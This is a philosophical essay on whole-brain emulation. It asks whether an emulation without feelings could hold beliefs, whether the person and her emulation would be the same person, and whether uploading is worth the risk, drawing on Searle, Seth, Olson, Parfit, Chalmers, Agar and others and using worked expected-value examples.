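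Block returned to the subject in a 2025 opinion article, where he asked whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. Block has long argued that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs, according to the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape. In the article he separates a role from its realiser. Fragility is a role, because a fragile thing is one that breaks when hit. The realiser is the physical structure that makes it break, which is different in a wine glass and a biscuit. Block complains that people who expect computers to become conscious assume that only the role matters, when the realiser might matter too. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't settle whether the realiser does matter.

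Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, tries to explain why the realiser should matter. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) makes a case that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth thinks that experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body and serve mainly to keep the body working. He suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas visual experiences mostly present objects in space. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive, and some may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. Seth concludes that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of.

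The firing example suggests only that an accurate model of a neuron has to include some of the cell's chemistry, not that the chemistry has to be real. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to his whole case, arguing that he shows such features could be essential but doesn't give strong evidence that they are. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is more sympathetic but points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Seth himself claims to have made consciousness in a computer less plausible, not to have disproved it.

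Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological theory is true either. He thinks functionalists could avoid that theory by holding that the functions that matter are below the level of neurons, perhaps among molecules or even subatomic particles. An emulation could then be conscious, but engineers would have to scan and model far more than a connectome. He doubts that they could copy every molecule even in the fairly distant future, and thinks the computation might be intractable.

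### Wants without feelings

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Mandelbaum in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He isn't surprised that a connectome might leave out something important. Every discussion of emulation he has seen in over thirty years has considered how much structure inside neurons a model would need, and nearly everyone expected that the wiring alone would not be enough. He also agrees that nobody knows whether emulations would be conscious.

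Hanson mainly disagrees with Mandelbaum's claim that emulations without motivations "will not do anything on their own". Hanson defines an emulation as having the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so it would do a job just as the person would have, whether or not it felt anything. He adds that employers today don't know whether their staff have real or fake wants, and don't need to know.

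A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Hanson was attacking a straw man. On the student's reading, Mandelbaum isn't describing an emulation that behaves exactly like a person but has fake wants. Wants include tendencies to seek some things and avoid others, and Mandelbaum thinks these tendencies require feelings. An emulation that copied only the connectome would lack them, and so it would behave differently. The student cites Mandelbaum's question about whether a copy could be you if it were a "sickly sloth" and you were full of energy. (The student still thinks the argument probably fails.)

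This seems a fair reading of at least part of Mandelbaum's argument, but it means the argument is about a poor emulation. If the model is sluggish because it lacks some of the brain's chemistry, it doesn't behave as the woman did, and engineers need to add more detail. Once it looks up flights as eagerly as she would have, it has the tendencies that the poor emulation lacked. It might still feel nothing, if feelings require real chemicals rather than simulated ones, but we could no longer tell this from its behaviour.

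For an emulation like that, Mandelbaum seems to use "want" in two senses. In step 4, a want is something a person feels, while in step 6 it is whatever combines with beliefs to cause action. The emulation has a state of the second kind, because something in it combines with its state about Lisbon to make it look up flights there. The theories in step 6 require beliefs to work together with such states, but they give no reason why those states have to involve feeling. The emulation could therefore have beliefs even if it felt no wants.

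People also want things without feeling anything at the time. A man may want for twenty years to pay off his mortgage, even while he is asleep. Someone who connects wanting with feeling could reply that a want is a tendency to have certain feelings, such as relief after the last payment, and that the emulation has no tendency to feel anything. Searle makes a similar claim about all mental states with content.

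### Searle's connection principle

Searle argued in the early 1990s that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. He calls this the connection principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Every state with content represents things in a particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape.
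2. Only conscious states and dispositions to have conscious states have aspectual shape.
3. So every state with content is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

For example, believing that the sister lives in Lisbon differs in this way from believing that she lives in the capital of Portugal. Searle thinks that while the woman is asleep, the only fact about her neurons or behaviour that settles which of the two she believes is that her brain could produce one conscious thought and not the other. If an emulation can't have conscious thoughts, then on his view none of its states is about anything.

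A functionalist can explain this example without consciousness. If someone asks the woman whether her sister lives in the capital of Portugal, she may say she doesn't know. The two beliefs have different effects, and an emulation would copy that difference whether or not it felt anything. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything besides potential consciousness that would distinguish original intentionality from a fake. Others have proposed alternatives. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996), for instance, replies with Millikan's account of functions, which defines content without mentioning consciousness.

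It is also unclear when a state "could" become conscious. Searle allows that people might have a desire for water that a blockage in their brains always keeps unconscious. As Block interprets him, they still have the desire because their brains are in the same state that makes other people aware of wanting water. Block objects that this lets in the hidden mental rules that Searle wanted to exclude. Many English speakers pronounce "ng" differently in "finger" and "singer", perhaps by following a rule they can never become aware of. But there could be people who are aware of the rule when their brains are in the same state. By Searle's reasoning, the ordinary speakers would then have the rule too, with a blockage keeping it unconscious.

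A defender of emulation could likewise argue that the emulation may have a blockage, since it has a state matching the woman's belief about Lisbon, and she could become aware of that belief. Searle could answer that people who can't feel their thirst share a physical brain state with everyone else, whereas the emulation's state shares only the formal structure of the woman's. His principle therefore counts against the emulation only when combined with his earlier claim that formal structure isn't enough.

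### Content that comes from experience

Other philosophers also think that content begins with experience. They call a state's aboutness "phenomenal intentionality" if the state has it just because of what it is like to be in that state. For example, having the experience of seeing a red cube is enough to represent a red cube. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes experience as the source of all content, including that of words, pictures and unconscious states. He says it seems to follow that without phenomenal intentionality there would be no aboutness at all.

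Terry Horgan and John Tienson argue that thoughts have a distinctive feel as well as perceptions. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They say it feels different to read it in each way, although the words are the same. They then imagine two beings whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the rest of their argument:

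1. The two beings' perceptions have many of the same contents.
2. Since it also feels the same to them to accept or reject what they perceive, they have the same beliefs about it.
3. These beliefs, together with what their other thoughts feel like, give them many of the same beliefs about things they don't perceive.

If this argument works, it shows that experience can be enough for belief. But both beings it compares have experiences, so it can't settle what a being without any could believe. Robert Wilson also disputes what Horgan and Tienson say about the feel of thoughts. He reports having the thought that George Bush was president on two occasions. The first time, it came with images and sounds from a televised speech, and the second time he noticed nothing particularly to do with Bush. If the same thought can feel so different each time, its content may not depend on how it feels.

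Some supporters of phenomenal intentionality argue that thoughts need experience to have definite content. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts attached to one another. Nothing about a person's brain, behaviour or surroundings seems to settle which of these she is thinking about, yet people think about rabbits, not attached parts. These supporters conclude that experience settles it. If they are right, an emulation without experience would have no definite thoughts about rabbits, and presumably none about Lisbon.

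The philosopher Adam Pautz objects that this argument leads to dualism. If the physical facts don't determine content but experience does, then experience can't be physical. Anyone who thinks experience is a biological process in the brain therefore can't use the argument against emulation. A functionalist can also say that people's thoughts are a little less definite than they seem, and that an emulation's thoughts would be no less definite than a person's.

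Someone can accept phenomenal intentionality without denying that the emulation has beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual version of the theory covers only actual states and allows for possible states whose content has nothing to do with experience. Nobody has made an emulation of a person yet, so its states could be an exception. Kriegel makes the stronger claim that there would be no content at all without experience.

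Supporters also disagree about how a state that isn't an experience gets its content. Some think the content comes from the state's disposition to cause experiences, and others think it comes from the state's connections to the thinker's experiences. An emulation without feelings has no experiences for its states to cause or be connected to. But Kriegel proposes that a non-experiential state has whatever content an ideally rational interpreter would give it, and that the interpreter's experiences are the source of that content. On his view, the emulation could believe that the sister lives in Lisbon without feeling anything, though its belief would have only derived intentionality, like an address-book entry.

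### Belief without experience

Daniel Dennett also explains belief by interpretation, but on his account the interpreter's experiences don't matter. Someone who adopts what he calls the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of the system's behaviour, the system really has those beliefs and wants, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

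The emulation easily meets this standard. Anyone who assumes that it wants to see the sister and believes that she lives in Lisbon can predict which flights it will look up. The prediction would be just as good if the emulation had no feelings. Functionalists usually also require the right inner states, and the emulation, unlike a table of stored answers, has them.

Seth accepts that the intentional stance can be useful, but warns that people who treat a machine as humanlike may then credit it with qualities it lacks. He also distinguishes intelligence, which is mostly about what a system does, from consciousness. An accurate enough simulation of intelligence may therefore be real intelligence, but a simulation of consciousness would be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness. Functionalists treat belief like intelligence in this respect, while Searle treats it like consciousness.

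| View of content | Does an emulation without feelings believe that the sister lives in Lisbon? |
| --- | --- |
| Functionalism | Yes, because its state has the right causes and effects |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Yes, because treating it as a believer predicts what it does |
| Teleosemantics | Yes, if copying passes on functions |
| Kriegel's ideal interpreter | Yes, but the content is derived |
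| Phenomenal intentionality that requires the thinker's own experience | No |
| Searle's connection principle | No |

Proving that consciousness requires living cells would therefore not prove that the emulation has no beliefs. That would follow only if content also required the thinker's own experience, or if Mandelbaum could show that belief requires wants that involve feeling. Otherwise the emulation could keep its belief about Lisbon and the woman's plans based on it, but lose the affection that gave her a reason to make them.

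The emulation would presumably also say that it is conscious. If belief doesn't need experience, it could sincerely believe this and be wrong about its whole inner life, a more extreme mistake than Joe's when his experience had only faded. If content does need experience, the emulation's words express no belief, so it can't be mistaken about being conscious or right about where the sister lives.

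## A person and her emulation both awake

On Sunday the woman promises her friend Anna that they will meet on Friday. On Monday technicians scan the woman's brain without harming it and start an emulation, which controls a robot body. On Tuesday both are awake, and each thinks, "I promised to meet Anna on Friday." Nobody can scan a brain this way. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls a harmless scan with enough detail the "holy grail" and sees no such technology on the horizon. But the case raises the question of which of the two, if either, is the woman who made the promise. A destructive scan would hide this question, because only the emulation would be left to claim to be her.

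Suppose for now that the person and her emulation both have thoughts, with the same content except perhaps for the word "I". That doesn't make them one person. Chalmers points out that if somebody killed him and spared his molecule-for-molecule twin, he would still be dead. Most philosophers therefore think that survival requires some connection over time, but they disagree about which one.

### Why they can't both be her

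On the most popular view, the connection is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, belief, intention and character in which later states depend on earlier ones. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, sets out a problem for the psychological view, which applies to Tuesday as follows:

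1. The woman who left the scanner is psychologically continuous with the woman who promised, and so is the emulation.
2. If that is enough for being the same person, each of them is the woman who promised.
3. Two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other.
4. So the woman and the emulation are one person.
5. But they are two, since one can burn her hand while the other feels nothing.
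6. So psychological continuity isn't enough.

The usual repair is to rule out branching. A later person is the woman who promised only if that person alone is psychologically continuous with her at that time. On Tuesday two people are psychologically continuous with her, so neither is the woman who promised. On this view she ceased to exist on Monday, even though somebody with her body got up from the scanner and noticed nothing wrong. Olson adds that Martians might be scanning his brain right now, in which case he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, a consequence he finds hard to take seriously.

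A defender could say that the woman stays with her brain if it survives and continues as the emulation only if it doesn't. This closest-continuer theory has a more natural result in the Tuesday case, but Olson thinks it is arbitrary. If she can survive a destructive scan without any of her original matter, it is hard to see why that matter should determine which one she is when the scan is harmless.

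The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a different conclusion in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity, and that one person can have these relations to two later people. On Sunday the woman could therefore look forward to both lives, whether or not either person would strictly be her. Chalmers considers this the best reply for someone optimistic about uploading, though he asks whether the emulation would then have the same rights as the woman to her possessions.

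Olson tests Parfit's view by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain harmlessly and then torture either the emulation or the person with his body, whichever he chooses. If scanning preserves what matters, he should be indifferent, but from a purely selfish point of view he would much rather they tortured the emulation. He suspects most people would agree, although he admits he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

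### Branches, types and tokens

Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, argues that people reach this kind of verdict by assuming it. When they imagine that "you" go on looking out of the same eyes, they have already assigned "you" to the original body. Seeming to stay in one place is poor evidence of identity, because a child who falls asleep in a car and wakes up in bed is still the same child, and a headset can make someone seem to be elsewhere without moving. If the woman and the emulation woke in identical rooms with bodies that felt the same, neither could tell by looking which of them she was.

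Wiley's own view, branching identity, is that the woman divides much as a cell does, and neither resulting person is the original or the copy. Each is the same person as the woman who promised, but they aren't the same person as each other. He avoids a contradiction by making the relation run only backwards in time. Ordinary identity runs both ways, though, because if Tuesday's woman is Sunday's woman, then Sunday's woman is Tuesday's. So branching identity seems closer to Parfit's relation than to identity. The argument from identical rooms shows only that the two might not know which of them had the original body, and a doctor could find out.

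Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks "same person" has two meanings, as "same word" does. A page that contains the word "the" twenty times has twenty tokens of one type. After a harmless scan, the woman is still the same token and the same type, while the emulation is only the same type. A destructive scan would therefore destroy the original token, but perhaps not what matters most.

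He supports this with a case in which someone will have a massive stroke within twelve hours and lose many memories and much of her intelligence. Aliens offer to make a healthy replica, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Most people he asked said they would choose the replica. He stipulates that she would rather live with the damage than die, so that she isn't choosing the replica merely to avoid living with it. If she still chooses the replica for selfish reasons, he argues, she must expect to survive as the replica. His poll was informal, but it suggests that people don't care solely about keeping the same body.

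The proposal's weakness is that people change. By Tuesday evening the woman and the emulation have had different days. If a type is an exact pattern, the woman is no longer the type she was on Sunday. If it is looser, Walker needs to say how much difference it allows. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies, and that the leading theories of identity assume it isn't. Olson objects to identifying people with patterns because a pattern can't fall asleep or wake up, and the same objection presumably applies to making a promise.

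But the theory has some appeal for questions of responsibility, the subject of *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*. Walker imagines a murderer who steps into a replicating machine that destroys his old body. If the law treats the replica as a new person, nobody is left to punish. People could escape debts and promises the same way. This is a good reason for courts to hold replicas responsible, but courts could do that without deciding that a replica is the murderer.

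### Bodies and gradual replacement

Olson thinks people are material things, probably animals. A material thing can change all its matter over time, as an animal does, but not all at once, and it can't be transmitted as information. On this view, the woman with the original body made the promise, the emulation is somebody new, and a destructive scan would have killed the woman. The same is true if people are brains.

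Gradual replacement makes the question harder. Chalmers compares three procedures and finds that they support opposite conclusions about the destructive scan:

- **Non-destructive uploading.** If the emulation isn't the woman while her brain survives, destroying her brain shouldn't turn the emulation into her. So she wouldn't survive a destructive scan.
- **Gradual uploading.** If surgeons replace 1% of her brain each month for 100 months, it is hard to believe that any single operation kills her. If she survives over years, she should survive the same replacements over hours or seconds, and then perhaps all at once. So she would survive a destructive scan.

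Chalmers leans towards the second conclusion, but he is reasonably confident only that people could survive the gradual procedure.

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that nobody should accept gradual replacement and reject the scan, because no particular speed of replacement could separate life from death. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car survives years of repairs, but if a garage threw away every part and built the same model from new ones, the owner would get a different car. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier states cause its later ones. On this account, new parts need time to become part of the object before their effects count as the object's own.

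Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which each replacement counts as an old part after three units of time. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97 old parts after ten units, replacing five per unit leaves 85, and replacing ten per unit leaves 70. Replacing all 100 at once leaves no old parts. By this measure, gradual replacement preserves the woman's brain even as it turns into silicon, whereas a scan produces a second brain. Weber accepts that some cases in between may be unclear, as with heaps of sand.

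Weber's argument also needs the premise that people survive only if their mental hardware does. Someone who thinks psychological continuity with any reliable cause is enough for survival can accept the claim about cars but deny that it applies to people. When critics objected that material objects don't jump from place to place, Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* that Yale University moved to New Haven, perhaps by decree, and that databases can move between computers. So the argument makes it reasonable to prefer gradual replacement, but gives someone with a broader psychological view little reason to reject the scan.

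### Continuity without content

The psychological views all depend on content, which their supporters usually take for granted. The following argument is a reconstruction:

1. Psychological continuity consists mainly of links between memories, beliefs and intentions.
2. A state is a memory of promising to meet Anna only if it is about Anna and the promise.
3. If Searle is right, and the emulation has only its program, none of its states is about anything.
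4. So the emulation has no such memories, beliefs or intentions, and isn't psychologically continuous with the woman.

The emulation might still arrive on Friday with flowers and ask after Anna's mother. This behaviour would not provide continuity, because continuity depends on mental states and behaviour is only evidence of them. Someone with a psychological view of survival would then agree with Olson that a destructive scan is fatal, and Parfit would have to accept that the scan preserves nothing of what matters. A functionalist can avoid these conclusions by rejecting the third step.

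Given the ban on branching, the argument makes the woman's survival depend on whether her emulation's states have content. If the emulation has no mental states, she has only one psychological successor, so she survived Monday. If its states do have content, she has two successors and ceased to exist. It is strange that the states of a computer in another room could determine whether the woman drinking coffee on Tuesday is the one who made the promise. This seems a better reason to give up the ban than to worry about whether the computer's states have content.

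Content might also change without disappearing. Parfit distinguished connectedness, meaning direct psychological connections such as remembering a particular day, from continuity, meaning overlapping chains of those connections. Suppose the engineers had put the emulation in a simulated town, and its word "Anna" gradually came to refer to a simulated friend there, as some externalists expect. Each such change would remove a direct connection with the woman who promised, so connectedness would weaken. Continuity needn't break, because hardly anything would change from one day to the next. Parfit could say that the woman had less reason to care about the emulation's life in thirty years than about its life next week. But her connection to her own future can also weaken with old age.

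### Who does "I" refer to?

The reference of "I" changes much faster than that of "Anna". "I" refers to whoever thinks or says it, so the emulation refers to itself the first time it thinks "I". This would happen even if the technicians copied everything in the woman's brain that governs how she uses the word.

The emulation's thought "I promised to meet Anna" is therefore true only if the emulation is the woman who promised. The table shows whether the thought is true on each view, assuming that the emulation has thoughts.

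| View | Who on Tuesday is the woman who promised? | Is the emulation's "I promised" true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological continuity with a ban on branching | Neither | No, and the woman's isn't true either |
| Parfit | Perhaps neither, but both have what matters | Perhaps not, but little depends on it |
| Branching identity | Both | Yes |
| Walker | The woman as type and token, the emulation only as type | True of the type, false of the token |
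| Animal and brain views | The woman | No |
| Temporal parts | Two people, who shared their lives until Monday | Yes |

The last view, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that people stretch through time as railway lines stretch through space, and two lines can share a track before they divide. So two people made the promise on Sunday with one voice, and both can truthfully say on Tuesday that they made it. Olson thinks this may be the best defence of uploading, but he doubts that the stretch of life ending in the emulation counts as a person. He thinks its parts would have to be linked by the kind of concern that his torture case seems to rule out. The view also implies, oddly, that Anna was dealing with two people on Sunday because of what technicians did on Monday.

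Wiley denies that the emulation's memories are false. If the woman once saw the Grand Canyon, the molecules in her eyes that absorbed the light are long gone, but she still remembers the view. He infers that it doesn't matter which atoms were there. This argument succeeds against the view that people must keep the same atoms, but Olson requires only that the atoms be replaced gradually, and the emulation doesn't meet that requirement.

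In 1970 Sydney Shoemaker proposed the concept of quasi-memory, which applies whether or not the person remembering an experience is the one who had it. A person quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it from the inside, somebody really had it, and it caused her apparent memory in the right sort of way. Ordinary memory is the special case in which she had the experience herself. Shoemaker wanted to answer the objection that explaining identity by memory is circular, because only the person who had an experience can remember it. Quasi-memory avoids the circularity because someone else could have had the experience. Chalmers suggests a similar notion for continuity of consciousness, so that people can describe a stream that divides without first deciding whose it is.

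If a scan is the right sort of cause, the emulation quasi-remembers promising. It could learn to think, "Somebody promised to meet Anna, and I remember it from the inside." That would be true on every view in the table. But the scan copied the thought "I promised", so the emulation would have to change the content of its thought to make it true, and it would have no reason to do that until it learned about the scan.

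The repair also doesn't settle whether the emulation owes Anna anything. Quasi-remembering a stranger's wedding vows wouldn't make someone married. The emulation may want to keep the promise as much as the woman does, but if it only quasi-remembers making the promise, it needs some other reason to think it is bound.

### Keeping the appointment

The woman remembers the promise and also intends to keep it. In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle argued that an intention is carried out only if the intention itself causes the act. Suppose the woman forgets the promise but runs into Anna by chance on Friday evening. She has met Anna but hasn't carried out her intention. On Searle's account, the intention's content is roughly "I will meet Anna because of this intention".

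Now suppose that the woman is ill on Friday and the emulation goes instead. Two words in her intention cause trouble. One is "this", which refers to the intention she formed, whereas the emulation acts on a copy that refers to itself. The copy exists because of her intention, so a causal chain still connects her decision on Sunday to the restaurant visit on Friday. Similarly, if she had written the appointment in her diary, forgotten it and gone because she read the entry, most people would say she had done what she intended. If a diary entry can connect an intention to an action after she has forgotten the intention, the scanner's part in the chain doesn't obviously break it.

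The word "I" raises a harder problem. The woman intended that she herself would meet Anna. If the emulation is somebody else, it has carried out its own intention and not hers, much as her brother would if he went in her place. If she survives as the emulation, she did meet Anna. Searle would say that if the emulation has only its program, it has no intention, so nobody has carried one out.

Some of her other plans don't involve her in this way. If she intends that somebody feed the cat, the emulation can see to it whether or not it is her. Chalmers suggests that people can reasonably care that their current projects succeed, even if they have no special reason to care about their own futures. How much comfort this gives depends on the projects. Walker distinguishes a writer who wants her novel finished from one who wants to finish it herself. The first could leave the work to an emulation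 without a view about identity, but the second would need to know whether the emulation was her.

### Two people with one plan

Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* helps explain why the woman's intention matters between Sunday and Friday. People can't work everything out at the moment they act, so they make plans in advance and fill in the details later. Once she has decided to meet Anna, she stops debating whether to go, looks for a way to get there and turns down other invitations for that evening. Her plans must also be consistent, so that she could carry out all of them if her beliefs were true.

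On Tuesday the woman and the emulation have the same plan, and they will probably fill in the details the same way. Each decides to take the car and to pay for dinner with the last of the money in the account. They can't both do this, because there is only one car and the money covers only one dinner for two. But as long as neither knows about the other, each has consistent plans. One person who intended both trips would be irrational, but neither of them is, because Bratman's demand for consistency applies to each planner separately.

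Once they learn about each other, each has a reason to reconsider, since she can no longer assume that the car will be free. In his later work on shared activity, Bratman says that people who act together need plans that mesh, with details that are compatible but not necessarily the same. The woman and the emulation may find this unusually hard at first because they think so much alike. For example, each might politely decide to let the other go, in which case neither would eat with Anna.

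The woman and her emulation need some difference between them to decide who goes. On the animal view, the woman made the promise and owns the car, so the choice is easy. Walker also gives her the better claim, because she is the same token as the woman who promised. On branching identity, neither has priority, and Wiley says that disputes over an unwanted branch are a matter for lawyers. Anna could release one of them from the promise, but if she released the emulation, she might be releasing someone who never promised her anything.

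## Searle's wager on whether to be uploaded

If scanning the woman's brain would destroy it, she would have to decide whether to go ahead while philosophers still disagreed about whether her emulation would think, feel or be her. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that she should refuse even if she thinks Searle is probably wrong about computers.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, answers the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to move their minds into computers and become millions of times more intelligent. Kurzweil is confident that computers will think, but he admits that science alone can't settle questions about consciousness. Agar asks what it is sensible to do as long as Searle might be right that a program can't produce thought. He doesn't try to prove Searle's claim.

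He calls the argument Searle's wager, after one by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal thought that even people who doubt God's existence should try to believe, because belief costs little and might earn them an eternity in paradise. With an infinite prize, any chance of winning is enough. Agar doesn't endorse Pascal's argument, and nothing in his own is infinite, so the odds matter. There are four possible outcomes:

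| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is her and thinks consciously | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She keeps her brain | A. She lives, with any enhancements a living brain can have | B. She lives, with the same enhancements, and has avoided death |
| She uploads and her brain is destroyed | C. She lives, free of disease and far more intelligent | D. She is dead, and a machine has replaced her |

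### Two claims about value

Agar first claims that outcome D would be a terrible loss. He expects most people who could upload to be healthy, unlike someone dying of cancer, who might have little to lose. He cites the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who thinks new therapies will eventually add years to people's lives faster than people use them up. De Grey calls this point longevity escape velocity and thinks there is a good chance that some people alive today will live for a thousand years. Agar relies only on the claim that such therapies will probably arrive before uploading. He thinks uploading is harder because it requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert everything relevant in it into computation.

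His second claim is that outcome C isn't much better than outcome A. He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Each chance is worth $100,000 on average, but most people would choose the first, because $1 million already buys much of what they want. Similarly, a woman with a biologically enhanced brain could live for centuries without disease and learn languages with ease, so she may have few desires that only a vast electronic intellect could satisfy.

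Uploading might even be worse by her present standards, because a radically enhanced mind might lose interest in the people and causes she cares about now, including her sister. Agar suspects that parents would find it as chilling to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they won't be able to protect them.

### The break-even point

Agar doesn't put numbers on these outcomes. John Danaher set out the wager as a comparison of expected values in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He found that Agar's two claims supported the conclusion for some values, but he couldn't prove that they always did. A simplified version shows that they don't always support it.

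Let a be the value of a successful upload, s the value of staying biological, and p the chance that uploading fails. A failed upload has value 0.

- The expected value of uploading is (1 − p) × a + p × 0, or (1 − p)a.
- The value of staying biological is s, whoever is right about computers.
- Uploading is therefore the better bet only if (1 − p)a is greater than s, which means that p must be below 1 − s/a.

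Suppose a is 1,000. If the woman expects to grow old and die at the usual age, she might put s at 200. The threshold is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she should upload unless the chance of failure is at least 80%. If medicine could keep her young for centuries, she might put s at 900, and the threshold would fall to 0.1.

| Chance of failure | Expected value of uploading | Better choice if s = 200 | Better choice if s = 900 |
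| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 950 | Upload | Upload |
| 20% | 800 | Upload | Stay |
| 70% | 300 | Upload | Stay |
| 90% | 100 | Stay | Stay |

Agar imagines someone who is 80% sure that Kurzweil is right, and argues that the remaining 20% doubt is enough to make uploading irrational. This is true only if staying biological is worth more than four-fifths as much as a successful upload. He adds that a doubt of less than 20% would also be enough, which requires staying biological to be worth even more.

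The estimate of s therefore matters more than Searle's argument. Years of reading about the Chinese room might raise the woman's estimate of p from 10% to 30%, which would lower the expected value of uploading from 900 to 700. A breakthrough in treating ageing could raise s from 200 to 900. If Agar is right that success might be worse than an enhanced biological life, s may be greater than a, in which case she should refuse even if she is certain that computers can think.

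These values measure how much each outcome matters to the woman, so they already reflect that each extra century or gain in intelligence may matter less to her than the last. She would count this twice if she lowered a because of it and then also demanded better odds for the same reason. If she also dislikes gambling with her life in itself, she would want a lower risk than the formula allows.

### How much risk is too much?

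Neil Levy, a philosopher then at Oxford, criticised an earlier version of the wager from Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End*, where Agar wrote that the wager requires only a non-zero probability that Searle is right. In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Levy objects that nobody could live by a rule against doing anything that might be fatal. Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives crossing the road as an example. The rule would also forbid some things that Agar accepts, such as replacing part of the brain with an electronic implant. Agar thinks this can be safe because different parts of the brain do different jobs, but that theory might be wrong, and the implant might end consciousness.

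Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he conceded that the risk has to be reasonably large, not just non-zero. In his 2011 article, he had already allowed that a tiny chance of Searle's being right might not justify refusing to be uploaded.

Agar still thinks the risk is large enough, and defends this with a principle of epistemic modesty. If other people have equally good access to the facts and no ulterior motive for disagreeing with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Agar admits that most philosophers of mind reject Searle's argument, but he thinks they should still give its conclusion a probability well above zero. He also notes that whether computers can think depends partly on other disputed questions, such as whether everything is physical.

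To show how seriously people should take their opponents, Agar imagines that an all-knowing being offers him a bet on his philosophical beliefs. If they are true, he wins a small sum of money, and if they are false, he dies. He is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher complains that this only restates the original wager. The example also leaves out what makes uploading tempting. If Agar's life is worth 1,000 and the money adds 1, he should refuse the bet when his chance of being wrong is above 1 − 1,000/1,001, or about one in a thousand. Almost any realistic level of doubt is higher than that, so he would be right to refuse, but this doesn't show that he should refuse a much larger prize at the same odds.

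Levy also argues that uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar thinks. According to Danaher, Levy suggests that a person could survive the loss of consciousness, under a modified version of the view that people are organisms. Agar and Danaher both find this puzzling, because an upload leaves the organism behind. Even if the woman survived this way, a life without experience might be worth no more to her than death.

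Agar's table may understate the risk because it has no column for an emulation that thinks consciously but is someone else. Olson, who believes people are material things, would expect this outcome from a destructive scan. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 20% chance that Searle is right and, if he is wrong, a 40% chance that the scan would kill her anyway. Her chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so p is 52%, before she allows for mistakes in the scan.

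Agar's other suggested risk is less convincing. He wonders whether an emulation might run too fast to be conscious, because people are unaware of the brain's fastest processes, such as the ones that keep them from falling over. But those processes are fast compared with the rest of the same brain. If engineers sped up the whole emulation equally, its conscious thoughts would still be as slow as before relative to its other processes.

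### The wrong starting point

Levy's remaining objection is to how Agar judges the gain. As Danaher explains in another post for the IEET, Levy compares a certain £1 million with a 1% chance of £150 million. Most people would take the certain million, although the gamble is worth £1.5 million on average. A multimillionaire might prefer the gamble, because another million would hardly change her life. Someone who had already lived for 300 years with an enhanced brain might likewise find more of that life less exciting than people do today.

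Levy accuses Agar of switching between two points of view. Agar imagines a future person with centuries of life to lose when he considers what someone could lose by uploading, but relies on the desires of people now when he considers what they could gain. The formula makes the mistake clear, because a and s have to be the same person's values at the same time.

Agar partly anticipated this. In his 2011 article he allows that someone as rich as Donald Trump might prefer the long shot at $100 million, and that people who were already superintelligent might be more impressed by what uploading offers. He answers that people have to decide before they reach that position. This is a good answer if he means superintelligence gained through uploading. It doesn't help with people who have already gained a great deal from biological enhancement, since they would have those gains when they decide.

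In his reply to Levy, Agar argues instead that the prize is less attractive than it looks. Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will eventually spread through the whole universe, and Agar thinks this could mean merging into a kind of group mind with little individuality. Someone who valued her individuality would have reason to give a low value to a. But if the woman only wants to go on much as before in a new body, it is unclear, as Danaher notes, how uploading differs from a long biological life. The values of a and s would then be close, and even a small risk would outweigh the benefit of uploading.

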